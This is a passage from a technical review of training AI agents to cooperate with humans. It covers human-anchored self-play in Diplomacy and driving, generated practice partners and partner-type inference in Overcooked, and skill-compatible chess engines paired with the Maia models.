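On most turns, the Diplomacy agent assumes that each player is equally likely to have a λ of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. It computes an equilibrium under that assumption, then plays as if its own λ were 0.0001. A player's score in Diplomacy lies between 0 and 1, so at λ = 0.1 an advantage of ten percentage points multiplies the odds of choosing an action by e, or about 2.7. At λ = 0.0001, an advantage of a hundredth of a percentage point has the same effect. The agent therefore departs from human play for very small gains, but it calculates those gains on the assumption that other players usually need larger ones to do the same.

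A best response to the clone also plays for the highest score among humanlike players, but it relies on the clone's blunders. People make serious blunders less often than their clones, so the agent will overestimate risky plans and misjudge positions that call for accurate defence.

### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues combined DiL-piKL with self-play to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. Both were trained like DORA, the self-play agent that did badly as an outsider, except that DiL-piKL chose the moves in practice games. The anchor policy was cloned from about 46,000 online games, using only the moves of the better half of the players. In training, Diplodocus-Low assumed that players had a λ of 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High assumed 0.01 or 0.1.

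The researchers first tested the agents in games with a varied population of other agents. They then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, so an even share is 14.3%. Each of the four agents played 50 games, and the margins are one standard error.

| Agent | Score with varied agents | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-Low** | 29% ± 1% | 26% ± 4% |
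| **Diplodocus-High** | 28% ± 1% | 27% ± 4% |
| **Human start, proposal network frozen in practice** | 20% ± 1% | – |
| **Best response to the clone** | 18% ± 1% | 23% ± 4% |
| **Human start, no penalty** | 15% ± 1% | – |
| **DORA** | 13% ± 1% | 13% ± 3% |

The tournament gives good evidence that human data helps. Diplodocus-High beat DORA by 14 percentage points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. Its lead over the best response to the clone was only 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6, so it could easily be due to chance, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. In the population of varied agents, that lead was a clear 10 points, but five of the eight agents also used DiL-piKL, which may have given Diplodocus an advantage.

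The players knew that each game included an agent but not which player it was. This prevented them from ganging up on it, but also from learning its habits over several games. To find out how the agents would seem to someone who could study them, the researchers asked three expert players to review anonymised games. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One expert described Diplodocus-Low as "very weak", while another called it "exceptional".

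The experts' criticisms of the other agents are consistent with a bad partner model being part of the problem. One expert thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do. In a game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to count on Russia not attacking. The agent trained as a best response to the clone offered support to nearly everyone, so the other players couldn't tell whom it wanted as an ally.

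As in Hanabi, starting from human play wasn't enough to keep an agent humanlike. Bakhtin and colleagues found that such an agent predicts human moves less accurately as training continues, unless something keeps it close to human play. Jacob and colleagues had earlier measured two agents' accuracy at predicting people's orders. DORA predicted 29.1% of them, and an agent that started from human play and had a frozen proposal network predicted only 37.8%.

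Unlike self-play alone, the penalty favours human habits over others that work equally well. Diplodocus-High's score rose a great deal during training while its predictions of human moves remained accurate.

### Half an hour of human driving

Diplodocus used thousands of games, but its developers didn't test whether fewer would have been enough. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues tested this question for driving, using a method they call spiced self-play. They trained clones on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of human driving. They used each clone as the anchor for a new agent, which learned from about 63 years of simulated self-play. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

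In the main test, the agent drove one car in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes that it hadn't seen in training. The other road users repeated their recorded movements and could run into the agent from behind, so the researchers separately counted the collisions that were the agent's fault. They compared their agents with SMART, an imitation model. The table shows percentages, and its last column is from a test in which the same policy drove every vehicle.

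| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Collisions with own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Spiced self-play** | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| **Spiced self-play** | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| **Spiced self-play** | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| **Spiced self-play** | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
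| **Imitation** | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 9.5 |
| **Imitation** | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the self-play agent's at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7%, less than half the rate of an imitation model trained on the full dataset. More data made little difference. Serious collisions fell even more. About 50 of the self-play agent's 213 at-fault collisions changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with about one of 62 for an agent with an anchor.

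The 30-minute clone used as the anchor drove poorly. When it controlled every vehicle, only 28% reached their destinations without an accident, compared with 97% for the agent anchored to it. The agent could learn to drive competently from the reward, so it needed the clone only to steer it toward the more human of many competent ways of driving.

The anchored agents kept larger gaps and gave way more at junctions. They took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for plain self-play. The self-play agent hurries because a later reward counts for less, while people want to arrive on time but don't usually try to save every second. But the anchored agents left the road about twice as often as the self-play agent, and with only 10 minutes of human data, the total number of collisions rose.

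The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the information that came from people. The agents practised in up to 50,000 recorded scenes of nine seconds each, or 125 hours of traffic, which supplied the road layouts and the road users' starting positions and destinations. When the team used only ten of these scenes, the at-fault rate with the 30-minute anchor was 14%. The agent needed this information, although it is cheaper to collect than good examples of human driving.

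How much data an agent needs also depends on what it has to learn. Drivers keep their lanes and choose a following distance all the time, so half an hour of driving contains thousands of examples. A Hanabi player may go several games without using a particular hint convention. This probably helps explain why a similar method trained on 1,858 Hanabi games did badly with humanlike partners, although the partners themselves were trained with such a method on more than 100,000 games.

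### Drivers that cannot react

A replayed driver never brakes for the agent, waits for it or takes advantage of its caution, so the main test measures whether an agent stays out of the way of people who behave as if it weren't there. The agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly among replayed drivers did this best. They were at fault in 0.2–0.3% of scenes on this test, but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves.

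The team also tested the agents with simple rule-based drivers, which follow a set path but brake to keep a safe distance. In the 200 scenes with the most interaction, the 30-minute anchor lowered at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% among replayed drivers, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among rule-based ones. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the second improvement is uncertain. The imitation model trained on all the data did worse than the anchored agents in the main test, but in these scenes its at-fault rate among replayed drivers was about the same as theirs, at 2.7%. None of the tests included a person who could respond to the agent.

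### Two directions for the penalty

Spiced self-play uses KL(τ‖π), the reverse of piKL's KL(π‖τ). The piKL penalty is infinite if the agent ever takes an action to which the anchor gives zero probability, while the reverse is infinite if the agent never takes an action that the anchor sometimes takes.

For the reversed penalty, the best policy is π(a) = λτ(a) / (c − Q(a)), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the results of both formulas for the earlier example, in which the anchor takes the better action 10% of the time.

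| λ | Better action with KL(π‖τ) | Better action with KL(τ‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 23% | 32% |
| **0.5** | 45% | 59% |
| **0.1** | Over 99.9% | 91% |

Compared with piKL's divergence, the reversed version lets the agent take the better action more often when the penalty is strong, but makes it keep more of the human habit when the penalty is weak. The reversed version may also suit a clone trained on little data, which can easily give almost no probability to a sensible action it never saw. For example, if the anchor always takes A and the agent takes B half the time, the reversed divergence is only ln 2, about 0.7, while piKL's is infinite.

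The choice between the two penalties may not matter much in practice. Jacob and colleagues effectively used the reversed penalty for their chess and Go agents and the other for their Diplomacy agent, and they didn't find the exact form critical.

Earlier driving agents also used anchors. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) reported more humanlike driving and better coordination with replayed drivers. But according to Cornelisse and colleagues, its simulator was so slow that training on 200 scenes took five days, leaving little opportunity to test different amounts of data.

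*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a large imitation model as the anchor. It applied the penalty in the same direction as piKL and added a reward for actions to which the model assigned high probability. This raised the agent's realism score on Waymo's test from 0.710 to 0.741. The imitation model receives the whole scene, while the agent receives only what is near it, and the model can score situations that never occurred in the recordings. With this guidance, the agent no longer needed a reward for reaching its destination. But the model was trained on the full dataset of 500,000 scenes, and in the main experiment pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training, so the anchor wasn't the only source of human behaviour.

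### Writing the conventions into the reward

Developers can also do without human driving data and put more of their own knowledge into the reward. GIGAFLOW, the system behind the self-play driver with nine tuned reward terms mentioned earlier, used this approach. It also varied the training conditions, for example by including "blind" drivers that couldn't see others, which teaches the rest to be careful. Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results with different software, but their Tartu agent didn't perform as well.

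A hand-written reward covers only the conventions its developers think of, which is why the Tartu cars ignored stop lines. A human clone can learn conventions that nobody has written down, such as how large a gap to leave. But it also learns people's bad habits, and developers can't remove a habit as easily as they can change a term in a reward.

Cornelisse and colleagues present their method as an alternative to this kind of tuning, but they compared it with self-play on their own very simple reward, so their results don't show whether half an hour of human driving would improve an agent with a carefully designed reward like GIGAFLOW's.

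### Using human data to make partners

An anchor affects how the agent behaves. Human data can instead be used to create the partners it practises with, which leaves the agent free to develop any style that works well with people. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used human data to train a model that can generate a wide variety of partners for Overcooked.

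The model has two parts. One summarises a player's style in 16 numbers, using a recorded game. The other predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. After training the model, the researchers can draw 16 new numbers for each practice game to create a partner whose style may lie between the recorded ones or combine several. A separate agent then learns to work with all these partners through reinforcement learning.

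For the best-performing version, the team first trained the model on 100,000 games between artificial agents. They then adjusted it using at most a few dozen human games, and drew new partners from around the average style in those games. In the evaluation, 80 people played in two kitchens. In the second, Multi-strategy Counter, the cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table shows average scores.

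| Source of practice partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious co-play population** | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| **Maximum-entropy population** | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| **Model of the maximum-entropy population** | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| **Human clone** | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| **Model of human games alone** | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| **Model of both** | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

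The model that combined both sources scored highest in each kitchen, but its lead over the human clone in the second kitchen wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.43). Adding human games to the model of the artificial population raised its score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by 5 in the other kitchen, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. A model of the human games alone did worse there than a plain clone, probably because it had too few games to learn from. The artificial games could teach the model the different ways a cook might behave, so the human games only had to show which of them were typical of people.

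These results also weaken the earlier finding that fictitious co-play beats training with a clone. The clone-trained agent scored about twice as much as the fictitious co-play agent in both kitchens. However, Liang and colleagues' fictitious co-play population had only 24 saved partners, compared with 96 in the original experiment.

### When the anchor holds an agent back

If two conventions are equally good, an agent loses nothing by following the human one. The penalty for departing from it becomes harmful when a different convention is better and enough partners already follow it.

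Take the earlier population in which a matching pair gets 1 for the humanlike convention and 1.5 for the alternative. If 40% of partners follow the humanlike convention, an agent can expect 0.4 from following it and 0.9 from the alternative. An agent without a penalty would always choose the alternative. Now give the agent a piKL penalty and an anchor that follows the humanlike convention 90% of the time:

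| λ | Agent follows the alternative | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 23% | 0.52 |
| **0.1** | 94% | 0.87 |
| **No penalty** | 100% | 0.90 |

The weaker penalty reduces the agent's reward very little. If 70% of the partners followed the humanlike convention, either penalty would reduce the reward by less than 0.02, because that convention would also yield more reward.

Reducing the penalty helps less if the agents have only each other to coordinate with. Suppose two agents with this same anchor play together, so each one's best policy depends on the other's. When λ is above about 0.29, the formula has only one solution, in which both agents follow the humanlike convention more than 90% of the time. Below 0.29, they could also settle on the better convention, but they won't reach it by starting from human play and following the reward. With a partner that follows the humanlike convention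 90% of the time, that convention is worth 0.9 and the alternative only 0.15, so neither agent has a reason to switch first.

Diplodocus avoids part of this problem by playing as a low-λ type itself. It can use a strong move that people rarely make, as long as the move doesn't need another player's cooperation. When a plan depends on another player's support, Diplodocus still favours plans that people would recognise, because of its assumptions about the other players.

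An anchor can also make an agent weaker without making it a better partner. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested this with a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The anchor was the "junior", a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The trained model was tested both alone and in handoffs, where one model passed work to the other. With a penalty weight of 0.001, it did as well alone as a model trained without a penalty, but handoffs didn't improve. With a weight of 0.1, its text was more predictable to the junior than that of any other method tested, but its accuracy alone fell by more than five percentage points and its handoff accuracy was the lowest of all. The penalty kept the model's writing close to the junior's, but the model was rewarded only for answers it wrote alone and was never trained to work with the junior.

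## Can an agent work out what kind of partner it has?

Most of the agents described so far follow a policy that their developers fixed before the agents met their partners. An agent could instead watch a new partner and adapt to it. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken in 2005 introduced the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar teammates, called ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues defined the problem formally and challenged researchers to build an agent that cooperates well with such teammates.

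In their example, a cyclist has a bad fall in a park abroad and several strangers run to help. They don't know who among them has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. They all want the same thing, so the only difficulty is deciding who does what.

Stone and colleagues also proposed a test for comparing two agents as ad hoc teammates. Researchers collect a pool of possible teammates, draw a team that can do the task, and remove one member at random. They fill the gap with each candidate in turn, and repeat this with many teams. The candidate with the higher total score is the better one, but only for that pool, so the ranking could reverse if the pool held human clones instead of self-play agents.

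*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the field's usual assumptions: the agents haven't coordinated beforehand, the developer can't control the teammates, and the teammates behave cooperatively. The last assumption excludes much of what happens in the game Diplomacy or in road traffic.

### A library of partner types

Stone and colleagues compare a complete ad hoc agent to a toolbox, with a tool for each class of teammate and a method for recognising the class. Type-based inference puts this idea into practice. The agent has a library of partner types, and type k has a policy πₖ(a | s), the probability that such a partner takes action a in state s. The agent gives each type a weight wₖ, which starts as its prior probability. After each action by the partner, Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

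wₖ′ = wₖπₖ(a | s) / Σⱼ wⱼπⱼ(a | s)

Let Qₖ(s, b) be the agent's expected score from taking action b in state s if its partner is of type k. The agent picks the action b with the highest weighted average, Σₖ wₖQₖ(s, b).

Suppose the agent is in a ring-shaped kitchen and has a library of two partner types, one humanlike and one trained by self-play. The probabilities are invented, but they reflect the finding that self-play agents tend to stick to one direction.

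| Partner's action | Probability if humanlike | Probability if self-play | Agent's belief that it is self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before play** | – | – | 50% |
| **Picks up an onion** | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| **Carries it clockwise** | 50% | 95% | 66% |

The agent learns almost nothing about its partner's type from seeing it pick up the onion, because both types would almost always do that. The partner's choice of direction is informative because the two types differ in which way they go.

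The two cooks then meet head-on. The agent can give way, which earns 0 points, or keep walking, which earns 2 if the partner steps aside and loses 2 if they collide. If a humanlike partner steps aside 70% of the time and a self-play partner 10% of the time, walking on earns an average of 0.8 points with the humanlike partner and loses an average of 1.6 with the self-play partner. Weighted by the probability of each type, the average is about −0.8, so the agent gives way. It should give way whenever the probability of a self-play partner is above one third. An agent that responded only to the most likely type would walk on at a 40% probability of a self-play partner, and lose points on average.

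### Learning the types from recorded play

A library like this needs a complete policy for every type, which designers usually have to supply. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, built an agent called TALENTS that learns partner types from recorded games between artificial agents. Like Liang and colleagues, they trained a model that summarises a player's style in a short list of numbers, called a latent variable, and can generate practice partners from it. They added a clustering program that groups players with similar numbers, and each group becomes a type. During practice, the agent receives its partner's type and learns which actions to favour with each type.

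With a new partner, TALENTS multiplies each type's weight by πₖ(a | s)^η, where η controls how fast it learns. With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. It then takes a small fraction α of the total weight and shares it equally among the K types:

wₖ ← (1 − α)wₖ + α/K

This step, called fixed share, lets the agent revise its estimate quickly when the partner's behaviour changes. Suppose there are two types, and the partner takes 20 actions that are each three times as likely under type A. The odds in favour of A rise to about 3.5 billion to one. If the partner then starts to act like type B, an agent using Bayes' rule alone needs another 20 actions to get back to even odds. With α = 2%, B's weight never falls below 1%, and B becomes the more likely type after about four actions. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without fixed share failed to adjust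 and scored less in the second half.

The team tested TALENTS with 12 new reward-trained partners in a harder version of Overcooked that has two recipes and time limits on orders. The table compares TALENTS with Liang and colleagues' method of generating practice partners and with a single best response to the whole training population. All three methods learned from a fictitious co-play population.

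| Kitchen | TALENTS | Generated partners | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 710 | 617 | 427 |
| **Hallway** | 636 | 538 | 366 |
| **Ring** | 596 | 395 | 289 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 34 | 38 | 56 |

TALENTS has a clear lead over generated partners only in Ring. Its standard errors in Open and Hallway are around 100 points, too large to establish a lead there. In Forced Coordination, Li and colleagues think TALENTS spent too much of its practice with unskilled partners and so received little reward to learn from. In a study with 119 people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives, although it had never trained on human data.

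Li and colleagues also say that with an unfamiliar partner, TALENTS will do no worse than the best response to the closest type it knows. But the theorem behind fixed share is about prediction, and the type that best predicts a partner's moves doesn't always lead to the best response.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show why a single agent trained to respond well to many partners may not adapt to each one, even if it has a memory. In their test game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or decline to guess. He learns the answer after each of the 16 rounds. Each self-play pair invents its own code, one of 4! = 24 ways to match letters to numbers. An ideal Bob would decline the first time he saw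 each of three letters, work out the fourth by elimination, and average about 13 points. But as the pool of Alices grew, a Bob trained with all of them increasingly settled on a fixed compromise.

Ni and colleagues' agent has a separate specialist for each group of similar partners. Neural networks predict the partner's intentions, such as putting an onion in a pot, and the agent uses the specialist for the group that seems to fit best. It starts each game with a random specialist because it hasn't seen the partner act yet. In Overcooked, it matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens. *CooT* trains a network to predict suitable actions directly from the recent history of play, without explicitly sorting partners into types.

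### What a partner can do and what it is about to do

A partner that never carries plates may prefer other jobs or may be unable to carry them. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for estimating a partner's abilities, so that the agent can use the estimates to plan different tasks. The program makes up 500 possible lists of abilities, plans how the pair would do the task with each list, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened.

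In a simulated household with 20 possible abilities, the program identified the partner's abilities almost perfectly within five tasks. In Overcooked, many plans work equally well, so knowing what the partner could do often didn't reveal what it would do. The method also struggled with 225 recorded games by 15 people, who rarely followed the planner's single best plan. Comparing each game with up to 50 varied plans instead reduced the share of abilities the method got wrong from 46–75% to 27–39%, depending on which abilities the player lacked. That is still a weak result. Each person played under three sets of restrictions, two of which each removed three of the ten abilities. Under those two sets, assuming that the player could do everything would have got 30% of the abilities wrong, only slightly more than the improved method's 29% and 27%.

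Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied partners that are often out of sight. Each cook sees only a 7 × 7 window around itself. The agent estimates its partner's position, next action and longer-term habits. During training, the researchers check these estimates against the partner's real position and actions, but in play the agent has only its own view. With 12 new reward-trained partners, its average score was 249 in the Open kitchen and 126 in Ring, compared with 166 and 77 for the best alternative. The estimates helped most with the partners that spent the most time out of sight. In a study with 66 people, the agent scored highest and was most often their first choice.

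### Several unknown partners

Stone and colleagues' test puts one new agent into a team. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) extends the problem to teams in which a developer controls several but not all of the agents. For example, company A's robots may have to work with company B's, and company A can't choose how many of each there will be. *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which each game starts with a new team drawn from separate pools of controlled and uncontrolled agents. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) notes that earlier methods typically assumed that the number and types of teammates stayed the same throughout a game.

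The number of possible teams grows quickly with the number of partners. With five types and six partners, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026) avoids listing them by keeping one weight per type for each partner, which takes only 30 numbers here. If a partner is replaced, the agent can delete that partner's weights and start again with the newcomer. Keeping the weights separate loses no information if the partners' types are independent. But if the partners are six robots from the same company, identifying one robot's type gives the agent strong evidence about the other five, which it doesn't use when the weights are separate.

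In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) classify the whole team instead. Their network estimates how closely recent play resembles that of each team it was trained on. During training, the agent receives extra reward when play becomes more like that of the high-scoring teams. They tested the agent with ten people who each played alone with it and ten pairs who played with it as a third cook. In the three-cook version of Forced Coordination, teams with this agent averaged 479 points, a statistically significant lead over the 435 and 423 averaged with two alternatives. It had no significant lead in the other two three-cook kitchens, and ten pairs is a small sample.

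### Finding out costs points

In the kitchen example, giving way is safe, but the agent learns nothing from it because either type of partner walks on when the path is clear. To learn which type it has met, the agent has to stand its ground, and it can expect to lose about 0.77 points by doing so. There is a 31% chance that the partner steps aside. If it does, the probability that it is a self-play agent falls from 66% to 21%, and walking on is then worth about 0.29 points per meeting. On average, the test therefore gains only 0.31 × 0.29 ≈ 0.09 points for each later meeting, so the agent needs about nine more meetings to recover the loss.

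The weighted average in the formula above leaves out this benefit of learning. Posterior sampling is a simple way to include some exploration. The agent picks one type at random according to the weights and acts for a whole game as if that type were correct. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* notes that posterior sampling is close to optimal in the long run for a single agent, but that extensions to games mostly assume known types or opposed interests.

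Giving a partner information can also mean giving up points. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling levers and share the total score. The teacher knows each lever's average score. The learner can't use the best lever, and always pulls whichever of the others has scored best so far. Suppose the best lever averages 10 points and the learner's two levers average 8 and 5, but bad luck has made the learner prefer the worse one. If the teacher demonstrates the better one instead of pulling the best lever, the pair loses an average of 2 points. If the demonstration has a 50% chance of changing the learner's choice, it gains them an average of 1.5 points for each turn the learner has left, so it is worth doing with two turns left but not with one.

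### Partners that adapt at the same time

If a teammate's strategy is fixed, the agent can learn it and play the best response. Stone and colleagues warn that the problem becomes much harder if the teammate adapts too. Suppose two drivers meet repeatedly, and each chooses the side that the other used last time. If one starts on the left and the other on the right, both switch at every meeting and they never match. If only one adapts, they match at the next meeting.

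Adaptation also makes the evidence harder to interpret. People who played with Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents learned to stay out of the agents' way, and an agent watching these people could easily have classified them as passive. They might have behaved quite differently with a more accommodating partner.

The partner swap in the TALENTS experiment doesn't test this problem, because both partners had fixed policies. *From Following to Leading* extends TALENTS by modelling how a teammate learns, so that the agent can steer the teammate towards a better strategy. That could end the chase if one agent leads and the other follows, but two agents that both try to lead can still clash.

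### Partners that fit no type

The weights show only which type fits better than the others, and all the types may fit badly. Suppose each of a partner's actions has a probability of about 10% under type A and 5% under type B. After ten actions, an agent that started with equal weights is 99.9% sure of type A, although A predicts the partner poorly. More observation can make an agent surer of the wrong type, as in the theory of persistent wrong models.

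One safeguard is to add a type that chooses among the six possible actions at random. It gives each action a probability of 17%, so it would soon become more probable than either A or B. The agent would then know that it didn't recognise its partner and could switch to a cautious policy.

Learned types have the same problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TALENTS can generalise only to partners that behave somewhat like those in its training data. Ni and colleagues' agent can choose the wrong specialist if its list of intentions is too coarse to distinguish two strategies.

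### Telling humanlike partners from reward-trained ones

There is very little direct evidence on whether an agent can tell humanlike and non-humanlike partners apart by their behaviour, and none of these experiments tested it. TALENTS learned all its types from artificial agents, so when it plays with a person it looks for the artificial type that fits best. Yang, Jeong and colleagues showed that their latent variable distinguishes individual partners fairly well, but those partners were all artificial agents trained on reward. In the tests of humanlikeness described earlier, human judges tried to pick out the person, but they watched recordings rather than playing.

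*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) tested one adaptive agent with both kinds of partner. The agent had trained with 16 self-play partners and could switch between several styles of play. In the five standard Overcooked kitchens, it scored 12–28% less with a human clone than with new self-play partners. The clone may just have been worse at the game, so the lower scores don't show that the agent misjudged it. In tests with 24 people, the agent scored at least 30% more in every kitchen than another agent that could switch styles. It therefore adapted usefully without having to work out which kind of partner it had.

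Reward-trained agents are harder to recognise in general than in the kitchen example, because they don't all have the same habits. If half of them prefer clockwise and half anticlockwise, a reward-trained stranger is as likely to go clockwise on its first lap as a humanlike partner that chooses at random. An agent can tell them apart only by watching several laps. The chance of five clockwise laps in a row is about 39% for the reward-trained stranger and 3% for the humanlike partner. But a person with a settled habit, or a clone of that person, would look just as rigid as the reward-trained stranger.

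Agents with a human anchor are harder still to recognise. If an agent follows policy π, each action raises an observer's log odds that it is following π rather than the human policy τ by an average of KL(π‖τ). piKL penalises this same quantity, so the penalty also limits how fast an observer can tell the agent from its anchor. An observer who starts with even odds needs about 30 actions to become 95% sure if the average is 0.1 per action, and about 300 if it is 0.01.

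The distinction also matters more in some tasks than in others. Ni and colleagues measure the similarity of two kinds of agent by dividing the score of mixed pairs by the average score of matched pairs. By this measure, the self-play and clone-trained agents that Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh tested have a similarity of 0.98 in Cramped Room and 0.06 in Forced Coordination.

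## What happens when a superhuman agent shares control with a humanlike one?

Even if an agent has correctly identified its partner as humanlike, cooperation can fail because the agent is a much stronger player. Its plans may depend on moves that the partner won't find, and one mistake by the partner can undo several good decisions. Researchers have studied this problem in team versions of chess, where a separate program can play each partner and it is easy to measure how strong and how humanlike each program is.

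### Maia and Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, and it learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores the most promising continuations.

Maia, the clone of human players, has a similar network. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built nine versions, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900 on the website Lichess, and trained each on 12 million games. That many games would take Leela from random moves to superhuman play, so Maia is weaker because of what it learns, not because of too little training. Each version is best at predicting players with ratings close to those it trained on. Maia plays the move it considers most likely and doesn't look ahead, because adding search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

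In positions from human games, the strongest Leela in the study chose the same move as Maia 57–63% of the time, depending on the version of Maia. If the two shared control of a game, they would probably choose different moves about two times in five.

### Two ways to share a move

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade et al., 2024) uses two games in which each team pairs a strong engine with Maia, and the partners can't consult each other.

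- In the coin-flip game, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it.
- In hand-and-brain chess, the strong engine is the "brain" and names a type of piece, such as a knight. Maia is the "hand" and chooses a move with a piece of that type.

An agent is skill-compatible if it does well alongside a much weaker partner. In the test, the agent and its weaker partner, Maia, played against a team of Leela and another Maia. An agent that scores above 50% must be a better partner for its own Maia, or a harder opponent for the other team's Maia, than Leela is.

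In hand-and-brain chess, the piece with the best move isn't always the best piece to name. Suppose the best knight move would give the team a 60% chance of winning, but Maia would find it only 30% of the time and otherwise play a knight move worth 40%. Naming the knight is worth 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%. If the best rook move is worth 55%, and Maia would find it 90% of the time and otherwise play one worth 45%, naming the rook is worth 54%. Leela would name the knight because it chooses as if Maia will play the best move.

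### Three agents that allow for Maia

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of agent that take the weaker partner into account. The first searches ahead much as Leela does, but uses Maia's predictions to guide the search towards moves that a humanlike player would probably make. The second looks only a short way ahead and averages over who might make the next moves. When a coin flip decides which partner moves next, the agent gives equal weight to a strong reply and to Maia's likely replies. The third is a version of Leela that the researchers trained further in the team game, so that it learned from the results it achieved with Maia.

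The look-ahead agent took about 66% of the points against Leela's team in the coin-flip game. In hand-and-brain chess, two of the agents took about 55%. But in ordinary chess, without partners, the look-ahead agent took only 14% against Leela.

The usual formula for chess ratings shows how large this reversal is. A player with a rating lead of D points can expect to score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

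By this formula, a score of 14% corresponds to playing about 315 points weaker than the opponent, and 66% to playing about 115 points stronger. The look-ahead agent's team was clearly stronger, even though the agent itself was much weaker than the other agent.

### Helping one Maia and tricking the other

An agent that accounts for weak players can gain in two ways. It can help its partner by avoiding positions in which Maia tends to go wrong, and it can trick the opposing Maia by creating such positions.

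Suppose the look-ahead agent is choosing between three moves in the coin-flip game. The numbers are invented. A mistake by either Maia lowers its team's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and each Maia has a 50% chance of taking its team's next turn.

| Move | Winning chance without mistakes | Chance that partner Maia would err | Chance that opposing Maia would err | Winning chance in the team game |
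|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 60% | 40% | 10% | 57% |
| **B** | 58% | 10% | 10% | 58% |
| **C** | 57% | 40% | 60% | 59% |

For move A, the last figure is 60 − ½(0.4 × 20) + ½(0.1 × 20) = 57. Leela would choose A because it plans as if strong players will make all the later moves. An agent that considered only its partner's mistakes would choose B, and one that considered only the opponents' mistakes would choose C. In ordinary chess against Leela, C would give up three points, which is one reason an agent built for the team game can do so badly there.

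Hamade and colleagues found that an agent that relied purely on tricking the opposing Maia took 62.5% of the points, and one that relied purely on helping its own partner took 57%. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from exploiting a weak opponent, which wouldn't help in a task without one, such as cooking in Overcooked. The 57% is the better guide to how much an agent can gain from cooperation alone.

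Leela's evaluations can mislead people just as they mislead a team that includes Maia. According to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), an engine's high evaluation of a position often depends on a precise series of best moves that most players can't find. A position that is winning for Leela may therefore be worth much less to a different player who has to continue from it.

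Playing like Maia is not enough to make an agent a good partner for it, so similarity alone can't explain the partner-aware agents' results. When a second Maia took the strong engine's place, its team scored only 7.5% against Leela's team in the coin-flip game and 27.5% in hand-and-brain chess. Some similarity might still help an agent that is already strong, by leading to positions that are familiar to Maia.

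### Choosing between two recommendations

In these team games, the rules decide when Maia moves. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) asked instead whether a team could improve by choosing when to use Maia's moves. They were inspired by tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, in which teams of a person and a chess program, known as centaurs, consistently finished first, although the best programs were already superhuman.

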